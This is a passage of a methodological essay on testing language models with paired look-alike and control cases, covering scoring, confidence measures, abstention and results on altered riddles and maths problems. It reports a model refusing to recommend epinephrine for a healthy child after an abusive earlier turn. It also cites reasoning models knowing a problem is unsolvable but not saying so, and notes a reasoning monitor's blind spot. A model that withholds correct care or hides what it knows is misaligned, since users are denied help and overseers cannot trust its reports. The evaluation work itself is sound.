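A decisive feature may look like a typing error. Someone who sees a subcooling of 18°F among readings that all suggest a leak might reasonably think the technician meant 1.8°F. Test writers can check for this by asking a practitioner to correct any mistakes in the notes. If the practitioner "corrects" the decisive feature, the writers can add to both the look-alike and its control that the technician took the reading twice.

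Some cases have two defensible answers, as some of the altered riddles mentioned earlier do. The main check is to have practitioners answer the cases blind, but a practitioner who gives the familiar answer hasn't necessarily found a fault in the case, because look-alikes are meant to fool people. Most of the chess masters missed the shorter checkmate, even though it was the right answer. Discarding every case that practitioners get wrong would remove some of the best ones.

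A better method is to record the practitioner's blind answer, then show them both answers with the reasons for each, without saying which one the writer intended. If the practitioner can still defend the familiar answer, the writer discards the case. If the practitioner changes their mind, the writer keeps the case and records the initial mistake for comparing the system with people.

*RAG-Stress* (2026), a test of how far language models rely on documents they receive, had two people independently judge each of 1,000 edited passages, with a third to settle disagreements. In the four English-language collections, 86% to 91.5% of the passages passed every check. Leaving out the rest changed one of the measured effects by about half a percentage point. Flawed cases matter more in a small set of look-alikes. If 10 cases in 100 have a wrong or disputed answer, they could account for most of a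 12% failure rate. When reviewers disagree about the correct answer, I would therefore discard the case rather than let a third person decide.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether their altered items were simply harder. On four datasets, researchers who hadn't written the items scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the altered versions than on the originals. The models' scores dropped much more on three of the four. On the fourth, a set of opinions for and against various claims, the model's drop was also small.

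The way cases are written can also reveal which ones are look-alikes. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared when the first sentence implied the second, so a model could do well partly by spotting such words. In a set of look-alikes, the altered detail might always be the last one, or the only one with an exact figure. Someone who knows nothing about the field can check for this by studying half the set, with each case marked as a control or a look-alike, and then sorting 40 cases from the other half, 20 of each kind. If the writing gives nothing away, they should get about 20 right, and would get 26 or more by luck only about 4% of the time. The two halves need different decisive features, because otherwise the person may learn what a high subcooling means and sort the cases by that instead of by how they are written.

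People who meet several look-alikes in a row will start to expect a trick. A language model that receives each case in a new conversation can't learn this from earlier cases, but an instruction to "read carefully" could have the same effect. To check for this, the tester can give some control cases among ordinary cases only and others among the look-alikes. If the solver rejects the usual answer more often in the second group, it has started to expect a trick, and the test needs more ordinary cases. With people, it also helps to compare their answers on the first few look-alikes with their answers on the last few.

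Finally, some test cases describe situations that couldn't happen. Purkayastha and colleagues ran a second test that added a patient's race and sex to each question, with an age of 45 if the question didn't open with one. They acknowledge that this could put a 45-year-old at the start of a case about a newborn. Published examples can contain errors too. A checklist for a blocked line in ACHR News' *Diagnosing a Restricted Liquid Line Can Be Tricky* has liquid leaving the condenser at 70°F in surroundings of 75°F. A condenser cooled by the surrounding air can't cool liquid below the temperature of that air, so one of the readings is probably wrong. For each look-alike, practitioners should say whether they have seen a similar case or at least explain how one could arise. The test should leave out any case for which they can do neither.

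Even a fair set of cases can lose its value once others have seen it. Published cases may end up in training data, and a developer who knows them can fix the system's errors on those cases but leave similar errors in place. Running a test on a company's online model also gives the company a copy, so the tester should check what the company may keep. To detect a leak, the tester can occasionally write a few new cases with the same decisive features and similar difficulty. If the system does much better on the old cases than on the new ones, it has probably seen the old ones.

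## Scoring answers, confidence and warnings

The tester runs the system on both the control and the look-alike in each pair and counts the results. In an invented example with 400 pairs, the system answers 360 controls correctly. On the look-alikes paired with those 360 controls, it gives the right answer 216 times, repeats the control's answer 108 times and gives some other wrong answer 36 times. Of the 108 repeated answers, 90 carry no warning.

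| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control accuracy | Right controls ÷ all pairs | 360 ÷ 400 = 90% |
| Pair accuracy | Pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs | 216 ÷ 400 = 54% |
| Trap rate | Look-alikes that get the control's answer ÷ right controls | 108 ÷ 360 = 30% |
| Silent trap rate | The same, counting only answers without a warning ÷ right controls | 90 ÷ 360 = 25% |
| False-warning rate | Right controls that carry a warning ÷ right controls | 18 ÷ 360 = 5% |
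| Change in confidence | Average of (confidence on look-alike − confidence on control) | 93% − 96% = −3 points |

Chen and colleagues use the first three scores for MedEinst, under other names. The trap rate can mislead when reported alone. If the system had repeated the control's answer only 36 times and given other wrong answers 108 times, its trap rate would be 10%, but its pair accuracy would still be 54%. Two systems may also get different controls right, so their trap rates would cover different pairs. It is fairer to compare them on the pairs whose controls both systems answered correctly.

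None of these scores uses the knowledge check, which the system must also pass for an error to count as a silent failure. Suppose the system passed the check for 340 of the 360 pairs, including 80 of the 90 with a silent error. The silent trap rate among the 340 pairs is 80 ÷ 340, or about 24%, so lack of knowledge explains little of the original 25%.

If the tester runs each case several times, averaging the scores is better than scoring only the most common answer. A system that mistakes a look-alike for the familiar case in two runs out of five would pass on a majority vote, yet it would mislead 40% of the people who asked.

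### What counts as a warning

Graders should not know whether a case is a control or a look-alike when they decide whether the answer gives its reader a reason to hesitate before relying on it. In the example, warnings appear on 18 of the 108 trapped answers (17%) and on 18 of the 360 right control answers (5%). Warnings are informative, but five out of six trapped answers have none.

For the silent trap rate, a tester can set a confidence cutoff that 95% of correct control answers reach, and count only figures below it as warnings. An earlier section counted any confidence lower than on the control as a warning, but someone using the system never sees the control, so they wouldn't know that 96% was a drop from 99%. The cutoff produces false warnings on about 5% of correct control answers, before counting any written warnings.

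The change within a pair is still worth reporting because it can show that the decisive feature affected the system even when the answer stayed the same. Evaluators should calculate it separately for trapped and right answers, and compare it with the change after a harmless rewording of the control.

In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" in questions about cause and effect with symbols, which left the right answer unchanged. On questions about the effects of an intervention, the models' confidence fell two to five times as much when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one as when they stayed right. One model's confidence fell 13.5 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second. Confidence may change differently when a system gives the familiar case's answer to a look-alike, since the system may have ignored the edit altogether.

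Yu and Zhou calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities. Stated confidence can be much less responsive. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, repeated assertions could make a model abandon a right answer while its stated confidence hardly changed. No model's average stated confidence changed by more than 7.9 points under any condition. Whether a test detects any doubt can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

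### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask for a probability along with the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way, all now well behind the best current models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. When asked to guess to within 20 years, they stated 81%, and the true chance was 92%. On these questions, the five reasoning models' confidence followed the true chance closely (an average correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models). This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to look-alike cases, which don't look hard, whereas guessing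 an age to within one year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20.

Some models' stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, the model stated 99% confidence on average, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. A classifier that used 15 visible features of confident answers, such as length and hedging, did little better, with an AUROC of 0.55.

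Models also tend to rate their confidence in an answer higher when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating reduced the overconfidence. A tester can use this method to look for doubt that the model doesn't express about its own answers, but the result doesn't show how confident the model would appear to an ordinary user.

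Asking for a confidence rating may also make a model recheck the case. Testers can check for this by leaving the request out of some runs and comparing the trap rates. If the finished product won't show a confidence figure, only written warnings should count.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. For a multiple-choice answer, the tester can read the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, testers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score low just because it is long. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3), or about 0.76.

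These probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of the same answers from five small open models after different prompts. The average AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, so which method looked better depended on the prompt. Average token confidence also rose from 0.15 to 0.73, so a cutoff chosen under one prompt can fail completely under another.

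Reasoning models also make it harder to measure confidence from token probabilities. Michael and colleagues point out that a model may already have written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning steps, which makes the letter C very likely as the final answer regardless of any earlier doubt. They couldn't get token probabilities from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

### Agreement over repeated answers

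A tester can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and calculating the share of runs that give the most common answer. This works with any model but multiplies the cost.

Pandey and colleagues measured agreement across five runs. It had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on school mathematics, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence. They then had the system decline to answer whenever its runs disagreed, and confident made-up answers to questions with a false premise fell from 75% to 3%.

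*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found agreement much less reliable on graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, though on only 48 questions with ten answers each. Some of the answer keys may have been wrong. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options, so a tester using multiple choice should shuffle them between runs.

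The two studies can both be right. A model that makes up a fact may well make up a different one next time, and the disagreement reveals the error. But a model that has matched a case to the wrong prototype will probably repeat the match in every run, which would look like near-certainty. Agreement could therefore be the most misleading of the three measures on look-alike cases, though neither study used them.

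Rewording the question between runs makes agreement a harder test. In *The Wording Effect* (2026), nearly one in five of the right answers that models were most confident about became wrong when the question was reworded without changing its meaning. Rewording exposes fragile answers, but as with the heart-attack patient, it does not expose a consistent false match.

Ding also compared the three kinds of measure on 50 questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the token probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The sample was too small to rank them, and none was reliable enough to use alone. For a test of silent failures, stated confidence matters most if users will see it. Agreement is a useful second measure, mainly for separating random errors from repeatable ones.

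Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, but it may remain less accurate on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With stated confidence averaged over the runs that agreed, training reduced this error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on data like the training data and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other data, where it was still nearly twice as large. Testers therefore need to check confidence on the look-alikes themselves.

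### Letting the system decline to answer

Declining to answer, or *abstention*, is the clearest warning a system can give. For a system that can abstain, *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it gives C right answers and E wrong ones on N cases, coverage is (C + E) ÷ N and selective risk is E ÷ (C + E).

The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage for every possible confidence cutoff. If confidence is informative, the risk falls as the system answers fewer cases. The table shows three points that the 360 look-alikes in the example might produce.

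| Rule for answering | Answers given | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 360 | 144 | 100% | 40% |
| Decline if there would be a warning | 306 | 110 | 85% | 36% |
| Answer only at 95% confidence or more | 180 | 81 | 50% | 45% |

The strictest rule produces the highest risk because the trapped answers are among the most confident. On ordinary cases, the same rule would probably lower the risk. The two kinds of case therefore need separate curves, because a combined curve will hide the risk on the look-alikes, as happened in the averaging example.

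The area under the curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives a simple way to calculate it by sorting the answers by confidence, finding the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaging those rates. Suppose one of four answers is wrong, so accuracy is 75%. If the wrong answer is the least confident, the rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06. If it is the most confident, the rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52.

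A system can lower its risk by answering fewer questions, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) shows how much the results can depend on the questions. At 80% coverage, a small model's error rate on school science questions was 36.9% using average token probabilities and 27.1% when the model checked its own answers. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, which are closer to look-alikes, the rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%.

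The harm a wrong answer does also matters. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a score that gives 1 − τ points for a right answer, subtracts τ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. An answer is therefore worth giving only if its chance of being right is above τ. With τ at 0.5, always answering the 360 look-alikes earns 0.1 points per case. With τ at 0.8, it loses 0.2 points per case, so the system would score higher by abstaining on all of them.

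In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test on 20 datasets, training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining questions they should not have answered. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model, helped models decline. An error still counts as silent if the model registers internally that a problem has no solution but doesn't say so, as *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports reasoning models often did.

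### From the test to everyday use

The silent trap rate of 25% is an estimate from 360 pairs. The usual formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of pairs. With p = 0.25 and n = 360, the interval is about 20.5% to 29.5%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this formula is unreliable for small tests. If a system makes no silent errors in 30 pairs, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 0% to 11% in this case, and common statistics software can calculate it.

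Both methods assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a decisive feature are not independent. Suppose the 360 pairs use only 20 decisive features, with 18 pairs for each, and results for pairs that share a feature have a correlation of 0.2. The interval roughly doubles, to about 9 points either way. Repeated runs of the same case don't count as new cases either.

Suppose 1 case in 200 in everyday use is a look-alike. Then 100,000 cases include 500 look-alikes, and a silent trap rate of 25% means about 125 silent errors. Sampling error alone gives a range of 103 to 147. The other 99,500 cases are ordinary, and a false-warning rate of 5% adds about 4,975 needless warnings.

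A trapped answer with a warning would occur on 5% of the look-alikes, or about 25. For each warning that could stop a trapped answer, there would be roughly 200 needless ones, so people would probably learn to ignore the warnings. Lowering the false-warning rate would therefore help a lot, unless doing so removes the few useful warnings.

The estimate of 125 depends on several assumptions:

- Natural look-alikes are as hard as the written ones. This is the most important assumption and the hardest to check. Fair test cases have a clear decisive feature, and real ones may be subtler, which would make the true figure higher. If the writers chose the most confusing cases they could think of, it would be lower.
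- The rate of 1 in 200 is right. At 1 in 1,000 there would be 25 silent errors, and at 1 in 50 there would be 500.
- The system would get the ordinary version of each case right. If it does so only 90% of the time, as in the test, the figures fall to about 113 silent errors and 4,480 needless warnings.
- People use the same model, prompt and settings as the tester did.

The first assumption raises a general problem. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's items from its accuracy on the wider population of items they represent. The interval above applies to the wider population only if the written pairs resemble a random sample of natural ones, which they hardly ever do. Running the system on even a few dozen real near-misses would give some idea of how far off the estimate is.

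### What a report must state

A report should give the counts behind every percentage, so that readers can recalculate the scores. It should also state:

- **The exact model version, the provider and the date.** Nobody had recorded the model versions behind Ding's main results, so Ding had to repeat part of the study with a known version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
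- **The reasoning setting.** This controls how much a reasoning model works through before it answers, and it can change both accuracy and the willingness to decline.
- **The full prompt.** This includes any request for a confidence figure and any instruction to be careful. For token probabilities, it also includes the text that preceded the answer.
- **The number of repetitions and how the tester combined them.**
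- **The human baseline.** A report should say how many practitioners answered the same cases blind and how they scored. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks for an explanation if there is no such baseline.
- **The excluded items, with reasons.** Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut one set from 230 to 86. They also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. In a test of silent failures, those replies are the warnings. Leaving them out of the example would make it look as though the system never gave one.

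## Results on altered puzzles and mathematics problems

Puzzles are an easy way to test language models for false matches. Famous puzzles appear all over the internet with their answers, so a model has probably stored them as prototypes. Changing a word or two is often enough to make the stored answer wrong, and most people can check the new answer without special training. Several research groups published tests of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Most of them compare accuracy on the original and altered versions, which shows how far performance falls but gives little information about whether the wrong answers included a warning that they might be wrong.

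### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer, as in the example of the cowboy and the horse called Friday. In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left.

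Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, each time in a new conversation. The prompt asked for "one definitive answer" and a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with the grades. The researchers recruited 100 people through Princeton University, who each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

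| Solver | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of the nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

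The models averaged 67.9% across both kinds of riddle and the people averaged 65.8%, so the overall scores alone would have hidden that they failed on opposite halves of the test.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, 90.8% of the errors came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. This suggests that the familiar form of the question caused most of the errors, but it isn't a trap rate, because a model can invent a new trick instead of repeating the old answer. The human scores partly serve as a knowledge check because they show that the altered riddles aren't hard. People's errors on the real riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% of them came from taking the riddle literally. But few of these people had a stored answer to misapply, since only 8 of their 600 answers involved a riddle they already knew, and the researchers left those out.

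A few of the intended answers are disputable. In one altered riddle, the solver must choose the safest of three doors, and the intended answer is the door to "a room of nothing", which an overly literal reader could take to mean a room without air. Items like this can't plausibly explain a gap of 34 points, especially since people did so well.

The study can't show how many of the errors came without a warning. The prompts asked for one definitive answer, which discourages hedging, and the researchers excluded replies that gave several answers or corrected themselves, which were the most likely to contain a warning.

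### What memorising a riddle does

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the real riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 almost exactly, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 managed three. The models that reproduced more riddles tended to solve more of them.

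An increase of one standard deviation in memorisation, measured by how closely a model reproduced a riddle, was associated with 43% higher odds of solving that riddle and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version. This is what one would expect if recognising a riddle leads a model to give the memorised answer whether or not it still fits.

A model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored 86% on the altered versions, compared with 35% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in about 3% of the altered riddles, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%.

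The reason for Gemini's lead is unclear. Fascendini and colleagues say that none of the responses used extended reasoning, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their providers' default settings. If any of those defaults included hidden reasoning, part of the difference could come from the setting rather than the model.

### How much warnings and examples help

The models might be correcting what looks like a typing error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. One original problem asks when two cars will meet if they drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

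The models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered text problems than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 86% to 23%. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored highest on the altered problems but still fell from 86% to 30%.

On the image problems, many of which used well-known optical illusions, scores dropped by an average of 35 points on the altered versions. GPT-4.5 had the highest score on the originals (91%) but one of the lowest on the altered versions (18%). Yan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models were much more likely to say where an image came from before answering. This probably helped them on the originals but misled them on the altered versions.

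The researchers then added a warning that the problems contained no mistakes and that the model should follow their literal meaning. This raised scores on the altered text problems by only about five points on average, so typo correction explains at most a small part of the drop. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 Pro improved from 21% to 32% on the altered problems but fell from 82% to 44% on the originals. The warning also often made models too strict about wording. Asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of "fair" and gave no definite answer.

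Solved examples helped too. The table shows the average gains on the altered text problems for nine of the leading models.

| Help given | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The original problem and its solution | 5.2 |
| The original problem, its solution and the warning | 12.5 |
| One other altered problem and its solution | 3.8 |
| Five other altered problems and their solutions | 10.3 |

The best model, o1, got only 49% right even with the most effective kind of help, which was seeing the original problem next to the altered one. It is surprising that this helped so little, because the comparison should make the difference easy to spot.

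The models did worst on 32 text problems that had no solution. Without help, none of the nine got more than 14% right. When given both the warning and another unsolvable problem as an example, GPT-4.5 got 58% right, but DeepSeek-R1 got only 11%.

If a developer says a line in the prompt has fixed this kind of error, a tester should rerun the control cases as well as the look-alikes. A model prompted to treat every case as altered can score well if it is tested only on the look-alikes.

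### Whether extended reasoning helps

Some models can run with extended reasoning on or off, which allows a fairly clean comparison. Yan and colleagues tested two models both ways. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* reports the same comparison for several more, using 80 variations of ten famous puzzles, with each item run 16 times. All of these models are from 2025.

| Test | Model | Altered items right, reasoning off | Altered items right, reasoning on |
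|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, text problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% | 25% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21% | 24% |
| *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, puzzles | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |

Reasoning made little difference in three of the six comparisons and lowered the score by 20 points or more in the others.

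*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* presents some evidence that models use the extra steps to return to the familiar solution. It compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with written solutions to the original and altered problems, and measured the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. In wrong answers, this share rose as the reasoning went on. Accuracy fell little when the share was below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that.

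Cutting the reasoning short isn't a good remedy. The study also added new conditions to mathematics competition problems, and Qwen3-32B solved 30% of these altered problems with its normal reasoning. Forcing it to answer after 2,000 tokens raised this to 51%, but its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%. Three hints, such as telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors, raised its score on the altered problems to between 36% and 43% and kept its score on the originals within about three points of 73%.

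These altered competition problems were hard to write. A language model proposed 450 altered versions of one set of 90 problems, and only 34 passed the automatic and human checks.

Phantom Recall, the puzzle collection by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, gives a more favourable but uncertain picture of reasoning. It contains 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles, and the leading models of early 2025 had been nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, got 60% right, while GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, got 30%. Reasoning models led by 10 points among Google's models and 8 among Anthropic's. But each of these comparisons appears to involve two different models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain could come from other improvements. The models without reasoning also solved some puzzles that the reasoning models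 missed, 18 for Google and 25 for Anthropic.

### Overlooking the decisive feature or explaining it away

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' altered puzzles include one about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, so the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and never meet. One model never mentioned that the ants all go clockwise, and another explained it away.

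One model wrote that each ant in effect flips a coin to choose its direction, and never mentioned that the puzzle had already specified the direction. Another wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Both answered 3/4. The second response is partly defensible, since the altered sentence reads like a mistake. A fairer version would state that every ant walks clockwise.

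*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes three ways reasoning models come to disregard a condition in a question. They may consider several readings of the wording and settle on one that fits the familiar problem. They may decide that the question contains a typing or translation error, as one model did when a puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem. Or they may attend to only part of the instructions. Phantom Recall gives an example of a fourth way, in which the model distorts the facts. In a well-known riddle, lions that haven't eaten for three years are harmless because they must be dead. When the period was changed to three days, one model still chose the lions' room and said the lions would be dead or extremely weak.

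Some reasoning models may explain the feature away more often than they miss it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* used a language model to judge whether models had recognized the puzzle's actual conditions within the first 15 paragraphs of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and three Qwen reasoning models had done so in 96% to 98% of runs but answered correctly in only 37% to 51%. Based on the published figures, about 95% of these models' wrong answers came after they had recognized the conditions.

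That figure is uncertain because restating the question may have been enough to count as registering it, and some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes rather than repeats of the familiar answer. Still, careless reading is unlikely to explain most of these errors.

A reader who doesn't know the right answer can still catch a model explaining a detail away, because a phrase such as "this is probably a typo" stands out in the written reasoning. If the model never mentions the detail, only a reader who already knows that it matters can notice the omission. Testers know which detail to search for in each response, but ordinary users don't. A monitor that checks reasoning for suspicious remarks would therefore miss the cases in which the model overlooked the detail.

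### Mathematics problems turned around

Sometimes a model's written reasoning contains the right answer but its final answer is wrong. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) created new problems by hiding a number in an existing problem, supplying the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. In one of these, a model correctly calculated that 100 − 101 = −1. It then rejected this result, writing that a number of feet can't be negative. It wrote instead that 100 − |−1| = 20 and gave 20 as its answer. The correct value of 100 − |−1| is 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem.

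This kind of error is probably rare. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 open models, some of them trained for reasoning, on reversed versions of six sets of problems. The models repeated the original answer, for any reason, in only 0.2% to 2.9% of their responses. The rate rose to 5.7% with a cruder method that left the original question in the text beside the new one, which makes it easy to answer the wrong question.

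The rates were lowest on the most recently published problems, which fits the idea that memorised answers were part of the cause. But the original answer also appears in the text of every reversed problem, so a model could have copied it from there.

Reversed mathematics problems are less likely than the riddles to trigger a stored answer, which matters when choosing test cases. They ask openly for a different quantity, and most school mathematics problems aren't famous. Accuracy after reversal rose for some models and fell for others. Even where the average hardly changed, models often solved a different set of problems than before. A fall in accuracy on reversed problems would therefore be poor evidence, by itself, of false recognition.

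### A reversed Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without the car and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three, which surprises most people who are new to the problem.

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) includes a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the right answer is to stay. Two of the doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants to win one of them, a billionaire's lost pet called the "golden sheep". The host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if there are two. The opened door reveals the ordinary sheep.

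| First choice | Chance of this choice | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6), or 2/3. Several models still gave the classic advice to switch.

The familiar doors and host probably led the AI systems to repeat the memorised Monty Hall answer, but the calculation may also have been too hard for them. A knowledge check could test this by posing the same calculation with coloured cards in place of the doors, sheep and car.

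The problem was one of 20 counterintuitive problems that Avena and colleagues gave to eight pairs of models from 2026, with reasoning on for one model in each pair and off for the other. Average accuracy was 59%, compared with 96% on 50 textbook exercises. Reasoning generally helped on the counterintuitive problems, and Mistral Large 3 was the only notable exception. GPT-5.4 with reasoning did best, at 84%. These results are more encouraging than those from 2025, although most of the problems weren't look-alikes of familiar ones.

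Avena and colleagues also disguised some well-known paradoxes without changing their structure or answers. Accuracy was almost perfect on nearly all of the familiar versions but dropped by more than 20% on the disguised ones. As with the riddles, whether a familiar appearance helped or hurt depended on whether the memorized answer was right.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a wrong answer to the prompt as the user's own opinion. When the opinion came with a justification taken from another model's mistaken response, accuracy fell by 34% relative to its earlier level, and reasoning did not clearly prevent the drop. Anyone who uses one model to check another's answers should therefore hide the first model's explanation at least until the checker has given its own answer.

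### Habits formed within one conversation

All of these tests concern habits that models acquired in training. In *MemTrapBench*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied habits that form within a single conversation, which is closer to what Luchins did with the water jugs. They used GPT-5.4 to write conversations of 18 to 40 turns that establish a habit, add unrelated material, and end with a question for which the habit is wrong. After human review, 1,050 cases remained.

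In one case, the earlier turns contain puzzles in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, and all of them can be solved with ordinary arithmetic. The last puzzle uses 4, 1, 1 and 1, which requires a factorial (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Gemini 3 Flash found this solution when given the last puzzle alone, but after the earlier turns it tried only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

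This isn't clearly an error. A user who has allowed only the four basic operations so far may well want to keep to them, and the standard rules of the game allow only those four. Wang and colleagues reply that the model uses the factorial when there is no history. That shows the history changed the model's answer, but not that the change was wrong.

In a more convincing medical case, the model first recommends epinephrine for a child with a severe allergic reaction. The user replies with abuse and says the drug would kill this child, who has a rare disorder. When the user later asks about a healthy child with the same reaction, the model refuses to recommend epinephrine, although it is the right treatment. On cases of this type, Gemini's correctness score was 92% without any conversation history and 66% with it. When the researchers kept the medical facts but removed the abuse, the score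 was 91%, so the model could evidently limit the warning to the first child.

Across all the cases, the full history lowered the average score of Gemini 3 Flash from 85% to 61%, and of Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, from 82% to 71%. The effect varied between models, and Qwen's score on the cases involving abuse rose slightly with the history. The scores also reflect format, relevance and efficiency, so they don't measure accuracy alone. The experiment's description mentions default temperature settings but no reasoning setting.

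Even a short conversation history lowered scores sharply. On one group of Gemini's cases, about moving from one task to another, the average score was 92% with no history, 36% with a quarter of the history and 31% with all of it. In a sample of 200 cases, telling the models to watch for such traps before relying on the history recovered 12 points for Gemini and 4 for Qwen.

A tester who always starts a new conversation will miss these failures. If the finished product keeps long conversations or remembers earlier ones, it makes sense to test each look-alike twice, once on its own and once after a run of ordinary cases.

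### Where the gap has narrowed

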